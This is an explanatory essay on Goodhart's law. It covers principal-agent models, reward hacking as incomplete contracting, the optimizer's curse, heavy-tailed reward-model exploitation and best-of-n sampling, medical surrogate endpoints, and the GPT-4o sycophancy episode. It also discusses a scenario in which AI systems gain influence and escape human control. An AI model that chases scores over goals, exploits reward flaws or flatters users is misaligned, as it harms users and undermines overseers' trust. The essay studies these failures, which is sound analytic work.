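Suppose that *a* units of effort on a task cost the agent ½*a*². The ideal is one unit on each task, which produces a value of 2 at a cost of 1, leaving a surplus of 1 for the two parties to share. An agent who does not mind risk and receives a bonus of *s* per unit of measured work will do *s* units of it and none of the other task. The surplus is then *s* − ½*s*², which is largest when *s* = 1 and equals one half. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that with costs of this kind the best contract always yields a share of the ideal surplus equal to the square of the cosine, which here is 0.71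 squared, or one half. With this bonus the agent does the ideal amount of the measured task, so the whole loss comes from the task he ignores.

Budde also shows that the angle can mislead when one task makes another easier or harder. If the two tasks in the example helped each other as strongly as those in his own illustration, the agent would put half as much effort into the unmeasured task as into the measured one, and the best contract would yield three quarters of the ideal surplus. Some welfare goods may also help each other. People who exercise with friends both improve their health and maintain their friendships, so a system that tracked only their health might do the friendships little harm.

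### Removing the human features

| Case | Measured task | Unmeasured task | Value produced | Value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best contract, risk-averse agent | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Best contract, agent who does not mind risk | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| System that pursues the score with the ideal case's resources | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0.41 |

The risk-averse agent in the table has *rσ*² = 1. The principal halves his bonus to spare him some of the risk, so he does half as much measured work, and she still has to compensate him for the remaining risk. Removing his risk aversion raises the surplus from a quarter to a half. An AI system without an income to worry about needs no such compensation. Noise can still cause a different problem by misleading people who use the measure to choose between options.

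An agent with no private cost of effort does not shirk and does not need to be paid to work. The measured task can still crowd out the other one, but only because computing time, money and the attention of the people the system is trying to help are limited. Suppose the system has two units of computing time, and each task yields the square root of the time spent on it. This is the same relationship between effort and cost as before, in a different form. An even split produces the maximum, √1 + √1 = 2. A system that pursues the score spends both units on the measured task and produces √2, or about 1.41, which is 71 percent of the maximum.

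The system is not necessarily a better bargain than the human agent, who produced half the attainable value. If each unit of computing time costs the owner one half, as the same effort cost the human agent, the surplus falls from 1 to 0.41. The human stopped after one unit of measured work because the bonus did not justify more, but the system continues until its computing time runs out. An owner who foresaw this would supply only one unit of computing time and end up with a surplus of one half. The distortion would then cost the owner as much as it did with the human agent, even though the system does not shirk or require pay.

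The figure of 71 percent depends on diminishing returns. Putting all the time into one task would lose nothing if each hour were as productive as the last and the two outputs added up, but it would lose everything if both tasks were essential, as with the remodeling contractor. For a list of welfare goods, the size of the loss depends on whether more of one good can make up for the lack of another, which is one of the questions Fletcher's list leaves open.

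Hidden effort is the remaining feature. Developers can record how much computing a system does, so it cannot pretend to work while idle. If they could also tell which good each unit of time served, they could require an even split and recover the full value of 2. This is difficult with friendship, because time logged as helping friends to meet may produce meetings without affection, and developers could not tell this from the log.

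The problem of hidden effort can also return through the company that runs the system. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), the agent chooses a language model and how many tokens (the small units of text these models process) to use on a task. The paper assumes that the client observes only the quality of the result and pays a share of its value. A company that pays for the tokens has a reason to use fewer of them, even if the language model has no interests of its own.

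An agent that cared about the principal's goal, and knew that both tasks mattered, would split its time evenly. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if the two parties share an objective, they can reach the ideal outcome without incentive pay. An agent that cared only about the score would neglect the unmeasured task, with or without a salary. Under the two-part test, distortion requires an agent that pursues the score in place of the goal, but the agent need not have private interests.

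### Rewards as incomplete contracts

An agent's private interests can help the principal. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, shows that firms do best to hire managers who are biased toward whatever the firm measures poorly. The firm can then offer strong bonuses for what it measures well, because the manager's own preferences keep them from neglecting the rest. This may explain why companies that say they are committed to social and environmental goals hire chief executives who care about those goals but tie little of the executives' pay to them. An agent with no interests of its own would not provide this protection.

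*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies the economics of incomplete contracts to AI. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what the parties should do in every situation, and almost all real contracts are incomplete. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if the contract mentions only boxes, because law, custom and common sense supply the missing terms. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research on AI systems that can fill the gaps in their instructions as people do.

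Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn the analogy into a formal model. Their AI system has no wage, no aversion to risk and no private cost of effort, only a limited budget to divide among the aspects of quality that its designers care about. The designers can score some of those aspects but not all, and Wang and Huang measure the incompleteness of the contract by the unscored share. The system acts as if it gave each aspect the weight

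*λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w* if the aspect is scored, and (1 − *λ*)*w* if it is not

where *w* is the aspect's true importance, *r* is the weight it has in the score, and *λ* is how far the score, rather than the true goal, drives the system's behavior. They prove that whenever *λ* is above zero and some aspects go unscored, the system falls short of the best result its budget allows. If the tasks respond to effort in the same way, it also spends too little on every unscored aspect.

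The proof assumes only limited resources, a score that leaves something out, and a system that responds to the score. It shows that some value is lost, but the loss can be small. In the two-task example with *w* and *r* both equal to 1, a system driven entirely by the score (*λ* = 1) produces 71 percent of the attainable value. It produces 77 percent at *λ* = 0.9 and 95 percent at *λ* = 0.5, where it gives the true goal and the score equal weight.

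Wang and Huang also offer an index for predicting which aspects a system will overdo. They divide the weight that the system gives each aspect by its true importance, and predict too much effort where the result is above 1 and too little where it is below 1. The threshold is wrong, as an example shows. Suppose *λ* = 0.5 and the score gives the measured task a weight of 0.8. The index is then 0.9 for the measured task and 0.5 for the other, which implies too little effort on both. But the system has to use both of its units of effort, and it puts about 1.5 of them into the measured task, where the ideal is 1. When the tasks are equally important and respond to effort in the same way, the index still ranks them correctly, so it can identify the one most at risk of neglect.

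Wang and Huang's other main result concerns systems that use many tools, such as search engines, calendars and payment services. Each tool adds at least one aspect of quality to score, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 aspects and 100 tools bring at least 5,050. Designers who could score five aspects per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 500 of the 5,050. The scored share will therefore shrink unless spending on evaluation grows about as fast as the number of pairs. The losses need not become large, since many of the unscored aspects may be trivial. Wang and Huang also accept that the effect weakens when effort on a scored aspect improves an unscored one.

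A lower *λ* is this model's closest equivalent to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage, since both reduce the influence of the measure. But the fixed wage relied on a teacher who would teach without a bonus and follow the school's instructions about how to divide her time. If a system pursued only its score, weakening the score would leave it with no reason to do anything useful. Weak incentives can help an AI system only if training has given it some concern for the goal, or a willingness to follow instructions. The term (1 − *λ*)*w* in Wang and Huang's formula represents that concern as an assumption, and the formula does not show how to produce it.

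### Would the losses be large?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a gradual catastrophe in which machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever is easy to measure. Companies would raise profits by manipulating consumers, and police forces would reduce complaints while creating a false sense of security. Some AI systems might also begin to seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this story does not fit what economists know about delegation.

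Agents can earn "agency rents", gains beyond their ordinary pay that arise because the principal can't see everything they know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents, and the principal's other losses, grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. So if AI systems do twice as much for people, people might lose twice as much to agency problems and still come out ahead. He adds that economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely intelligent, and that the losses in those models are typically modest. He imagines a 12-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be worse off on average with cleverer ones. Ben Garfinkel has raised a similar doubt, noting that living standards have risen while societies relied on more and more proxies.

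Christiano answered that his scenario does not require unusually large rents, because ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems richer and more influential. People could become wealthier in absolute terms while losing control of the future. If that led to conflict, they could be worse off in absolute terms too. He argued that the child in Hanson's example suffers when a neighboring monarch gets cleverer advisers, because keeping up means deferring more and more to advisers at home. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) has since applied the idea of rents to language models, and it treats frequent audits as a way to limit those rents.

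Stuart Armstrong objected that advisers have sometimes deposed their rulers. In the discussion of his reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, he described this as a kind of agency failure that economists seldom if ever list. A commenter there said the useful comparison is between child and adult rulers. If advisers deposed both equally often, that would be some evidence that a gap in wisdom between adviser and ruler does not make the problem worse, but nobody in the exchange gave figures.

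Christiano also pointed out that the models assume both the principal and the agent are perfectly rational. Hanson replied that a few models pair a principal of limited rationality with a fully rational agent, and that they show no huge additional losses. But such models are very rare, because economists have mostly wanted to study the reverse case, such as a sophisticated firm dealing with a confused customer. Models in which the agent can do something harmful that the principal has never thought of are rare too. For example, an owner who rewards a system for reducing carbon dioxide, and has thought of only one way to do it, may unknowingly reward a method that kills people. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett has suggested that this result is too obvious to interest theorists.

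How much an owner loses by delegating can depend heavily on whether she knows every action the agent can take. Suppose the two-task example had a third action that raises the score as easily as the measured task but does twice as much harm as that task does good. An owner who knew about it would offer no bonus and would be no worse off than if she had never delegated. An owner who didn't know would offer the same bonus as before. The agent would then do one unit each of the measured task and the harmful action, producing a value of 1 − 2 = −1 before accounting for the agent's effort. Modest losses in models where the owner knows every possible action are therefore weak evidence that losses would be modest when she doesn't.

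## Does choosing the highest-scoring option disappoint even when nobody games?

Choosing the highest-scoring option can disappoint people even when they delegate nothing. Suppose a health ministry runs honest trials of 100 programs and adopts the one with the best result. The programs' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each trial adds an error with the same distribution, so no single estimate is biased, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning program scores about 3.5. Because value and error vary equally, each accounts on average for half of any score, so the winner's true value averages about 1.8.

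The ministry will be disappointed, but it was still right to choose the highest-scoring program. A program picked at random would be worth 0 on average, while one picked using a perfect measure would be worth 2.5. By using the noisy trials, the ministry gets about 71 percent of that 2.5.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this kind of selection error the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their simplest case, three options are all worth nothing and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, yet the highest estimate averages 0.85. The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when neighboring options differ by one standard deviation of error and 0.21 when they differ by two, up from 0.22 and 0.05 in the original paper.

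An official who cared only about patients and one who cared only about trial results would choose the same program from these trials, and it would fall short by the same amount. Their motives make no difference because choosing the highest score from noisy results is enough to produce the shortfall.

### Small schools

In the late 1990s the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation began to support small schools across the United States, and other large charities joined it. One argument for small schools was that they were unusually common among the schools with the best results. Wainer and Harris Zwerling checked this argument against reading scores from 1,662 Pennsylvania schools with a fifth grade (Wainer 2007, *The Most Dangerous Equation*). Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools were among the 50 smallest, four times as many as chance would suggest, but so were nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools.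 Across all the schools, size made almost no difference to fifth-grade scores, and in eleventh grade the larger schools did better.

The explanation is a formula that Abraham de Moivre published in 1730. The error in an average is

*σ* / √*n*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of individual results and *n* is the number of people averaged. If a school tests 25 children, luck moves its average four times as much as it moves the average of a school that tests 400. Small schools therefore crowd both ends of any ranking. According to Washington Monthly's *why the best performing schools are small schools* (2013), Wainer and Zwerling's complaint was that the charities had looked only at the top.

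Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. The schools reported honest scores and did not choose their size to impress a foundation, and the foundation had nothing to gain from backing schools that were merely lucky. More devoted officials would have made the same mistake with the same list. The foundation could have avoided it by looking at the bottom of the ranking, without changing anyone's incentives.

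It is less clear how much damage the mistake did. Wainer writes of more than a billion dollars spent on a statistical error, but the $1.7 billion he cites covers all the foundation's education grants up to 2001, and he acknowledges that people made other arguments for small schools. In 2005 the foundation moved away from breaking up large high schools. Education Week (2006) reported on a Michigan State University study that found no significant advantage in smaller schools for the urban and minority students it considered. Education Next's *Another MDRC Study Confirms Wisdom of New Small High Schools* describes later research that found new small high schools in New York raised graduation rates among disadvantaged students. The policy may have been partly right, but the list of top schools was poor evidence for it.

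When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the option with the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes five actions that are each worth $10 and five that each lose $20. Estimates of the good actions' values have a standard deviation of $2, and estimates of the bad actions' values have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate will belong to a bad action about nine times in ten, while a random choice would land on one only half the time.

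### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward the average before comparing them, and to move the noisiest ones furthest:

adjusted estimate = average + *k* × (score − average)

Here *k* is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors. For the ministry, *k* is one half, so it would cut the winner's score from 3.5 to 1.8 and get what it expected. It would still choose the same program, because it would shrink every score by the same proportion.

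When some scores are noisier than others, the adjustment can change which option ranks first. Suppose that schools' true averages vary around 500 with a standard deviation of 20, and that the error in a school's score has a standard deviation of 20 if it tests 25 children and 5 if it tests 400. If the small school scores 550 and the large one 540, the adjusted estimates are 525 and about 538, so the large school is the better choice.

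The adjustment depends on knowing how widely the true values and the errors are spread. Arbital points out that a search over a very large set of options will tend to find any flaws in those assumptions. Suppose the ministry assumes that the error in each of its 100 trials has a standard deviation of 1, but in just one trial it is 10. The program in that trial will come first more than a third of the time. When it does, its score will average about 10. The ministry will halve the score and expect a value of about 5, but the program will be worth about 0.1 on average.

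### When a few errors are enormous

Under a normal distribution, an error more than three standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 740 cases, and one more than six above the mean occurs about once in a billion. Heavy-tailed errors become rare much more slowly as their size increases. Under a power law, for instance, doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times rarer, however large it already is.

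An occasional botched trial has a similar effect. In the last column of this table, one trial in 100 has an error with a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1, and nobody knows which.

| Programs compared | Winner's score, all trials sound | Winner's true value, all trials sound | Winner's true value, 1 trial in 100 botched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

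If all the trials are sound, the ministry will be more disappointed when it searches through more programs, but it will also end up with a better one. If some trials are botched and it searches through 1,000 programs, it will nearly always pick one whose trial was botched, and do little better than if it had chosen at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove several results for errors that are independent of the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further is useless, and strong when it is harmful. If both the goal and the error are normally distributed, the measure gets worse at ranking the top candidates, but so slowly that selecting for higher scores still improves the goal. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat fatter tail than the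 normal, the goal rises to a plateau. With a power-law error, the goal rises and then falls back to its average before selection.

"Harmful" here means worse than a milder selection would have been. As long as the error is independent of the goal, even very hard selection is no worse than choosing at random. If true values have a heavier tail than the errors, the highest scores remain an excellent guide to those values.

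El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how selective it is safe to be when the errors have a heavy tail. If the measure has a correlation of *ρ* with the goal, the smallest safe fraction to select is roughly

*α* = √(1/*ρ*² − 1)

At a correlation of 0.9, which most institutions would be very happy with, one should select at least about the top half of the options. Selecting only the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule would be far too strict for normally distributed errors. In the ministry's first example, the correlation is only 0.71, yet choosing the best of 1,000 options works well.

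Someone who knows the shape of the tail can still avoid most of the loss. If the ministry knows that one trial in 100 is botched, it should expect a program that scores 4.5 to be worth about 2.0, and one that scores 10 to be worth almost nothing, because a score that high almost certainly comes from a botched trial. After this adjustment, a higher score no longer always means a higher expected value, so the best choice is often not the highest-scoring program.

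### Errors that depend on the goal

Assuming that the goal and the error are independent is convenient but often wrong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, dependence between them changes little, and the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter. The paper calls this case benign.

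They then construct an example in which the error has a heavy tail and the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. Hard selection now drives the goal to its minimum, well below what a random choice would give. In this example a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster, the reverse of what the results for independent errors would suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already found a case in which harder selection lowers the goal without limit. The errors in that case average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but their tails are heaviest where the goal is worst.

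A footnote in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that light tails don't guarantee a good choice either. Suppose true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The measure is exact except for ordinary options, those with values between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. An option truly worth more than 6 is a one-in-a-billion event, so a score above 6 is far more likely to come from an ordinary option with a lucky error of five or six. Selecting harder for high scores makes it more likely that the chosen option is ordinary.

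### The tails of real reward models

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because the reward model makes errors, they usually add a penalty for moving the language model too far from its original version. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each output.

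Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the rewards have a heavy tail. A model that produces an answer with a reward of 1,000 in one reply out of 100, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10. Under a heavy tail, such answers are already common enough in the original model that making them this frequent adds little to the penalty. If the model produces answers with higher and higher rewards in a smaller and smaller share of replies, its average reward can grow without limit while the penalty shrinks toward zero and its usefulness stays at its original level. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of usefulness, the penalty works, and developers who relax it get a more useful model. The heavy-tail proof shows only that the bad solutions exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training may well not reach one.

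Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, then searched for texts that one of the models would overrate. The results mostly looked light-tailed. The best text from the search was so improbable that producing it in 1 percent of replies would have incurred a large penalty and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. But other researchers had found that training against reward models eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the models' errors depend on the quality of the answer, so that features that earn undeserved reward also tend to make the answer bad.

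Later work suggests that whether the tail is heavy depends on how one searches for high rewards. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that open reward models look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when they trained a small model to exploit a reward model by searching directly over tokens, which can produce nonsense with a high reward, the rewards developed a heavy upper tail under the KL penalty. A second reward model, not used in training, gave the outputs higher ratings at first and then lower ones. With a penalty that more severely punishes large changes in the probability of any one output, its ratings leveled off instead. The second reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, but the experiment suggests that a measure can look light-tailed in every test on ordinary outputs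 and still have a heavy tail when a system searches for high scores.

### Picking the best of many answers

Developers can also leave the model as it is, sample *n* answers and keep the one with the highest reward. This method, best-of-*n* sampling, is the ministry's problem in almost pure form. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze it for questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers have a higher average reward, *μ*ᵣ against *μ*ᵥᵥ, but the rewards of wrong answers are more spread out, with standard deviations *σ*ᵣ and *σ*ᵥᵥ. With few samples the averages decide, and more samples help. With many, the spread decides, and the top answer is increasingly likely to be wrong. If both sets of rewards are normally distributed, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

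*n*\* = exp[(*μ*ᵣ − *μ*ᵥᵥ)² / 2(*σ*ᵥᵥ − *σ*ᵣ)²]

Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, they catch up at about 7 samples, and if it is 1.25, it takes about 3,000. Wrong answers can come out on top because their scores vary more, which is also why small schools topped the rankings. This can happen without heavy tails.

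Noise in the human judgments used to train the reward model also matters. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were noise, about the rate at which human raters disagree, and choosing among more than 16 answers made the results worse. Combining several reward models reduces the problem without removing it, according to work cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). One would expect this if the models share some errors, since averaging cancels only the others.

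*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-*n* is limited to answers the original model can already produce. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model, 100 samples will include such an answer about 1 percent of the time, and 10,000 samples about 63 percent of the time. Training has no such limit in practice, because it can make a very rare answer common.

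### One optimizer and a list of goods

An AI system that estimated the effects of many plans on people's health and friendships, and adopted the plan with the highest total, would be subject to the optimizer's curse whatever its goals. It could also compare far more plans than a foundation can. If its estimates were sound, the wider search would be worthwhile even though the chosen plan would tend to do less good than estimated.

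When a system optimizes a list of goods, shrinking its estimates can shift gains away from the goods that are harder to measure. Suppose that plans vary equally in their true effects on health and on friendship, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, but that the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for health and 2 for friendship. A system that adds the raw scores and picks the best of 100 plans will expect a total gain of about 6.3 but get 2.0 on average, split evenly between the two goods. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from errors in the friendship scores. If the system first shrinks each estimate to allow for its error, the total gain rises to 2.5. But health then accounts for 2.0 of that and friendship for only 0.5, down from 1.0, because the noisy friendship estimates get little weight. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the extra health can make up for the lost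 friendship.

Selection error therefore also affects a single optimizer with no conflict of interest, but in its simple form people lose only part of the gain they were promised. Serious loss requires more, such as errors that are much larger for some plans than for others, have heavy tails, or are worst where the outcome is worst. The system's aim matters here too. A system that cared about the goods, and understood how its measures go wrong, would pass over a plan that scored 10 for one that scored 4.5. A system that cared about the goods but misjudged the errors would choose the 10 by mistake, as the charities may have done with small schools. A system that pursued the score would choose the 10 even if it knew the evaluation was botched.

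## What happens when a good is pursued through a stand-in measure?

In the health ministry's trials, the scores were noisy but measured the right thing, so choosing the option with the best score still tended to improve people's health. A stand-in measure can fail even without noise, because acting on it can improve the measure while the good itself stays the same or gets worse. The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where doctors trying to keep patients alive chose drugs that killed some of them.

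### Three points of intervention

Manheim and Garrabrant separate the causal cases by where in the chain someone intervenes. With friendship, the chain might be

affection → hours together → diary entries

Falsifying the diaries changes the measurement directly. Filling people's evenings with company changes a step between affection and the diaries, so the hours people spend together no longer depend on affection.

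The measure and the good may also share a cause. Free time lets people make friends and also lets them spend evenings in company:

affection ← free time → hours together

A shorter working week gives people more free time, which is the shared cause, so it may well increase both. But once everyone has plenty of free time, the remaining differences in hours come from other things, such as whether someone sings in a choir. The hours are then a weaker guide to friendship, and a system that kept choosing policies by them would produce smaller and smaller gains in friendship.

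These patterns explain why a good may fail to improve. The good can also get worse if the action affects it by a route that bypasses the measure. *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development* lists unintended drug effects among the reasons a change in a medical marker may not predict how patients feel or whether they survive.

### The arrhythmia drugs

A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system, which may then cause extra beats, in which the main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* recounts that these beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Heart attack survivors who had extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly. Encainide, flecainide and similar drugs suppressed the beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives.

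The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this expectation. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited 2,309 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine to find a drug that reduced the extra beats on each person's heart trace. They found one for 1,727 people (75 percent) and randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo. So everyone who took a drug in the main trial had already shown the desired response.

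The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial after an average of ten months. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count.

| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests, 1989 report | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause, 1989 report | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) |
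| Deaths from any cause, final count | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) |

At the 1989 rates, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 22 people who took them. A doctor with 20 such patients would have seen, on average, 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them, and could hardly have noticed the difference. Nonfatal problems such as fainting, angina and heart failure were equally common in both groups, so they gave no warning either.

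Encainide and flecainide block sodium channels, as *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* explains. Heart cells use these channels to pass on the electrical signal that makes them contract. Blocking them suppressed the extra beats but evidently also made fatal rhythms more likely, though in 1991 the investigators still did not know how.

The drugs looked better than they were because ease of suppression and survival shared a cause. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests at about 60% of the rate of patients whose beats were hard to suppress. Most of that difference remained after the investigators adjusted for other differences between the patients. A doctor comparing patients who responded to the drugs with those who did not would have seen better survival among the responders and might have credited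 the drugs. Only comparison with the placebo group showed that similar patients did better without the drugs.

In 1988, a doctor who cared only about survival would have prescribed these drugs, and so would one who cared only about heart traces. The failure could therefore happen without any conflict of interest between doctor and patient. Once the results came out, the first doctor would have stopped, but the second would have had no reason to.

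*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* discusses Holman's argument that the episode was a case of massive bias from drug company funding. Company money may help explain why so many doctors trusted the drugs, but the drugs would have been just as dangerous if a charity had promoted them.

### How often surrogates hold up

Medical researchers call a stand-in of this kind a surrogate endpoint. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate markers usually predict which patients will live longer, but more rarely predict which treatments will make them live longer. A marker may fail to predict a treatment's effect because the treatment affects survival without acting through the marker, or because doctors change a patient's other treatment in response to the marker.

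Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs based on surrogates, such as whether a tumor shrinks, and has required companies to confirm the benefit later. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed up 90 uses of cancer drugs approved this way between 2012 and 2020. Trials showed longer survival for 27 of them and no survival benefit for 30, while the effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33. Drugs approved on surrogates therefore lengthened survival in just under half of the uses with a known result.

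The benefits were also uneven. Naci and colleagues estimate that early access gave older Americans about 76,000 extra years of life, more than two-thirds of them from three approvals. In their model, only four of the 90 uses shortened lives, so a bad surrogate usually led to the approval of a useless drug rather than a deadly one.

Patients may value a drug that makes them feel better without extending their lives, but companies seldom show that their drugs do this either. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) examined 77 confirmatory trials for drugs that the FDA had moved to regular approval. At the time of that move, 25 trials showed longer survival and nine showed better quality of life. Over a median of five more years, evidence emerged of longer survival for seven more uses and better quality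 of life for four more.

A trial that finds no survival benefit does not prove that the surrogate is bad, because deaths are rarer than changes in a marker, so an effect on them is harder to detect. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated trials of cancer screening, which found a significant effect on advanced cancer 76 percent of the time but on cancer deaths only 37 percent of the time. Some of the 30 failures may therefore be drugs with small survival benefits that the trials missed.

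Outside cancer, researchers often have little evidence on whether a surrogate marker reliably predicts how treatments affect patients. *Analysis Suggests Additional Evidence Necessary for Surrogate Markers* (Jordan, 2024) describes a review led by Joshua Wallach of 37 markers that the FDA lists for chronic diseases. For 22 of them, no published meta-analysis compared treatments' effects on the marker with their effects on patients. Some surrogates are strong. Joseph Ross, a researcher quoted by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, names a standard breathing test for chronic lung disease and protein in the urine for certain kidney diseases. A marker may also be reliable over its usual range but mislead when doctors push it further, as with intensive blood-sugar control in diabetes.

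Despite this record, drug developers now rely more on surrogates. According to RAPS, the share of cancer drug trials with survival as a primary endpoint fell from 40 percent in 2006–2010 to 18.7 percent in 2021–2025.

### Health spending in place of health need

Many US health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to choose them. Tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates cited in *Augmentation or erosion*. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues examined one of them, using the records of 49,618 patients at an academic hospital. The algorithm estimated need by predicting how much each patient's care would cost:

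illness → care received → spending

But the middle step also depends on access to care. Less money went to Black patients than to equally ill white patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients the algorithm rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5.

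Nobody had to game the scores for this to happen. The algorithm predicted costs equally well for both groups, so checking the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem. A developer who cared only about sick people might have chosen spending because health systems already record it. The study did not name the developer, whose motives are unknown. The link between spending and need was already distorted before anyone acted on it, unlike the link between extra heartbeats and survival.

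Researchers have since worked on choosing better targets. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Obermeyer and colleagues developed a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate, but cautions that the original finding came from one algorithm at one medical center. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study which patient information an algorithm should use when its target is a stand-in. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool for comparing possible targets. Its developers tested it on total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions, and report that records from 1,024 patients were enough to identify the least biased target.

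A count of chronic conditions is closer to need than spending is, but a condition normally enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes an attempt to predict strokes from medical records. Some of the best predictors, such as a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy, made no medical sense. The model had mostly learned to recognize people who use health care a lot, because the records showed a stroke only if the patient had reached a doctor and received the right tests and billing code.

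### User approval in place of help

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Four days later, the company began withdrawing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

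Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and released it, which it later called the wrong decision.

The users had rated the answers honestly, and training made highly rated answers more likely, so the model needed no plan to deceive anyone. A developer who cared only about users' welfare could have trusted the same figures. OpenAI also gains commercially when people like its product, and its own account doesn't let us determine how much that influenced the decision. A system could have drifted into flattery while caring about its users, if it took their approval as evidence that it had helped them. One that cared only about approval would also have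 flattered them, and would have continued after learning that the flattery did harm.

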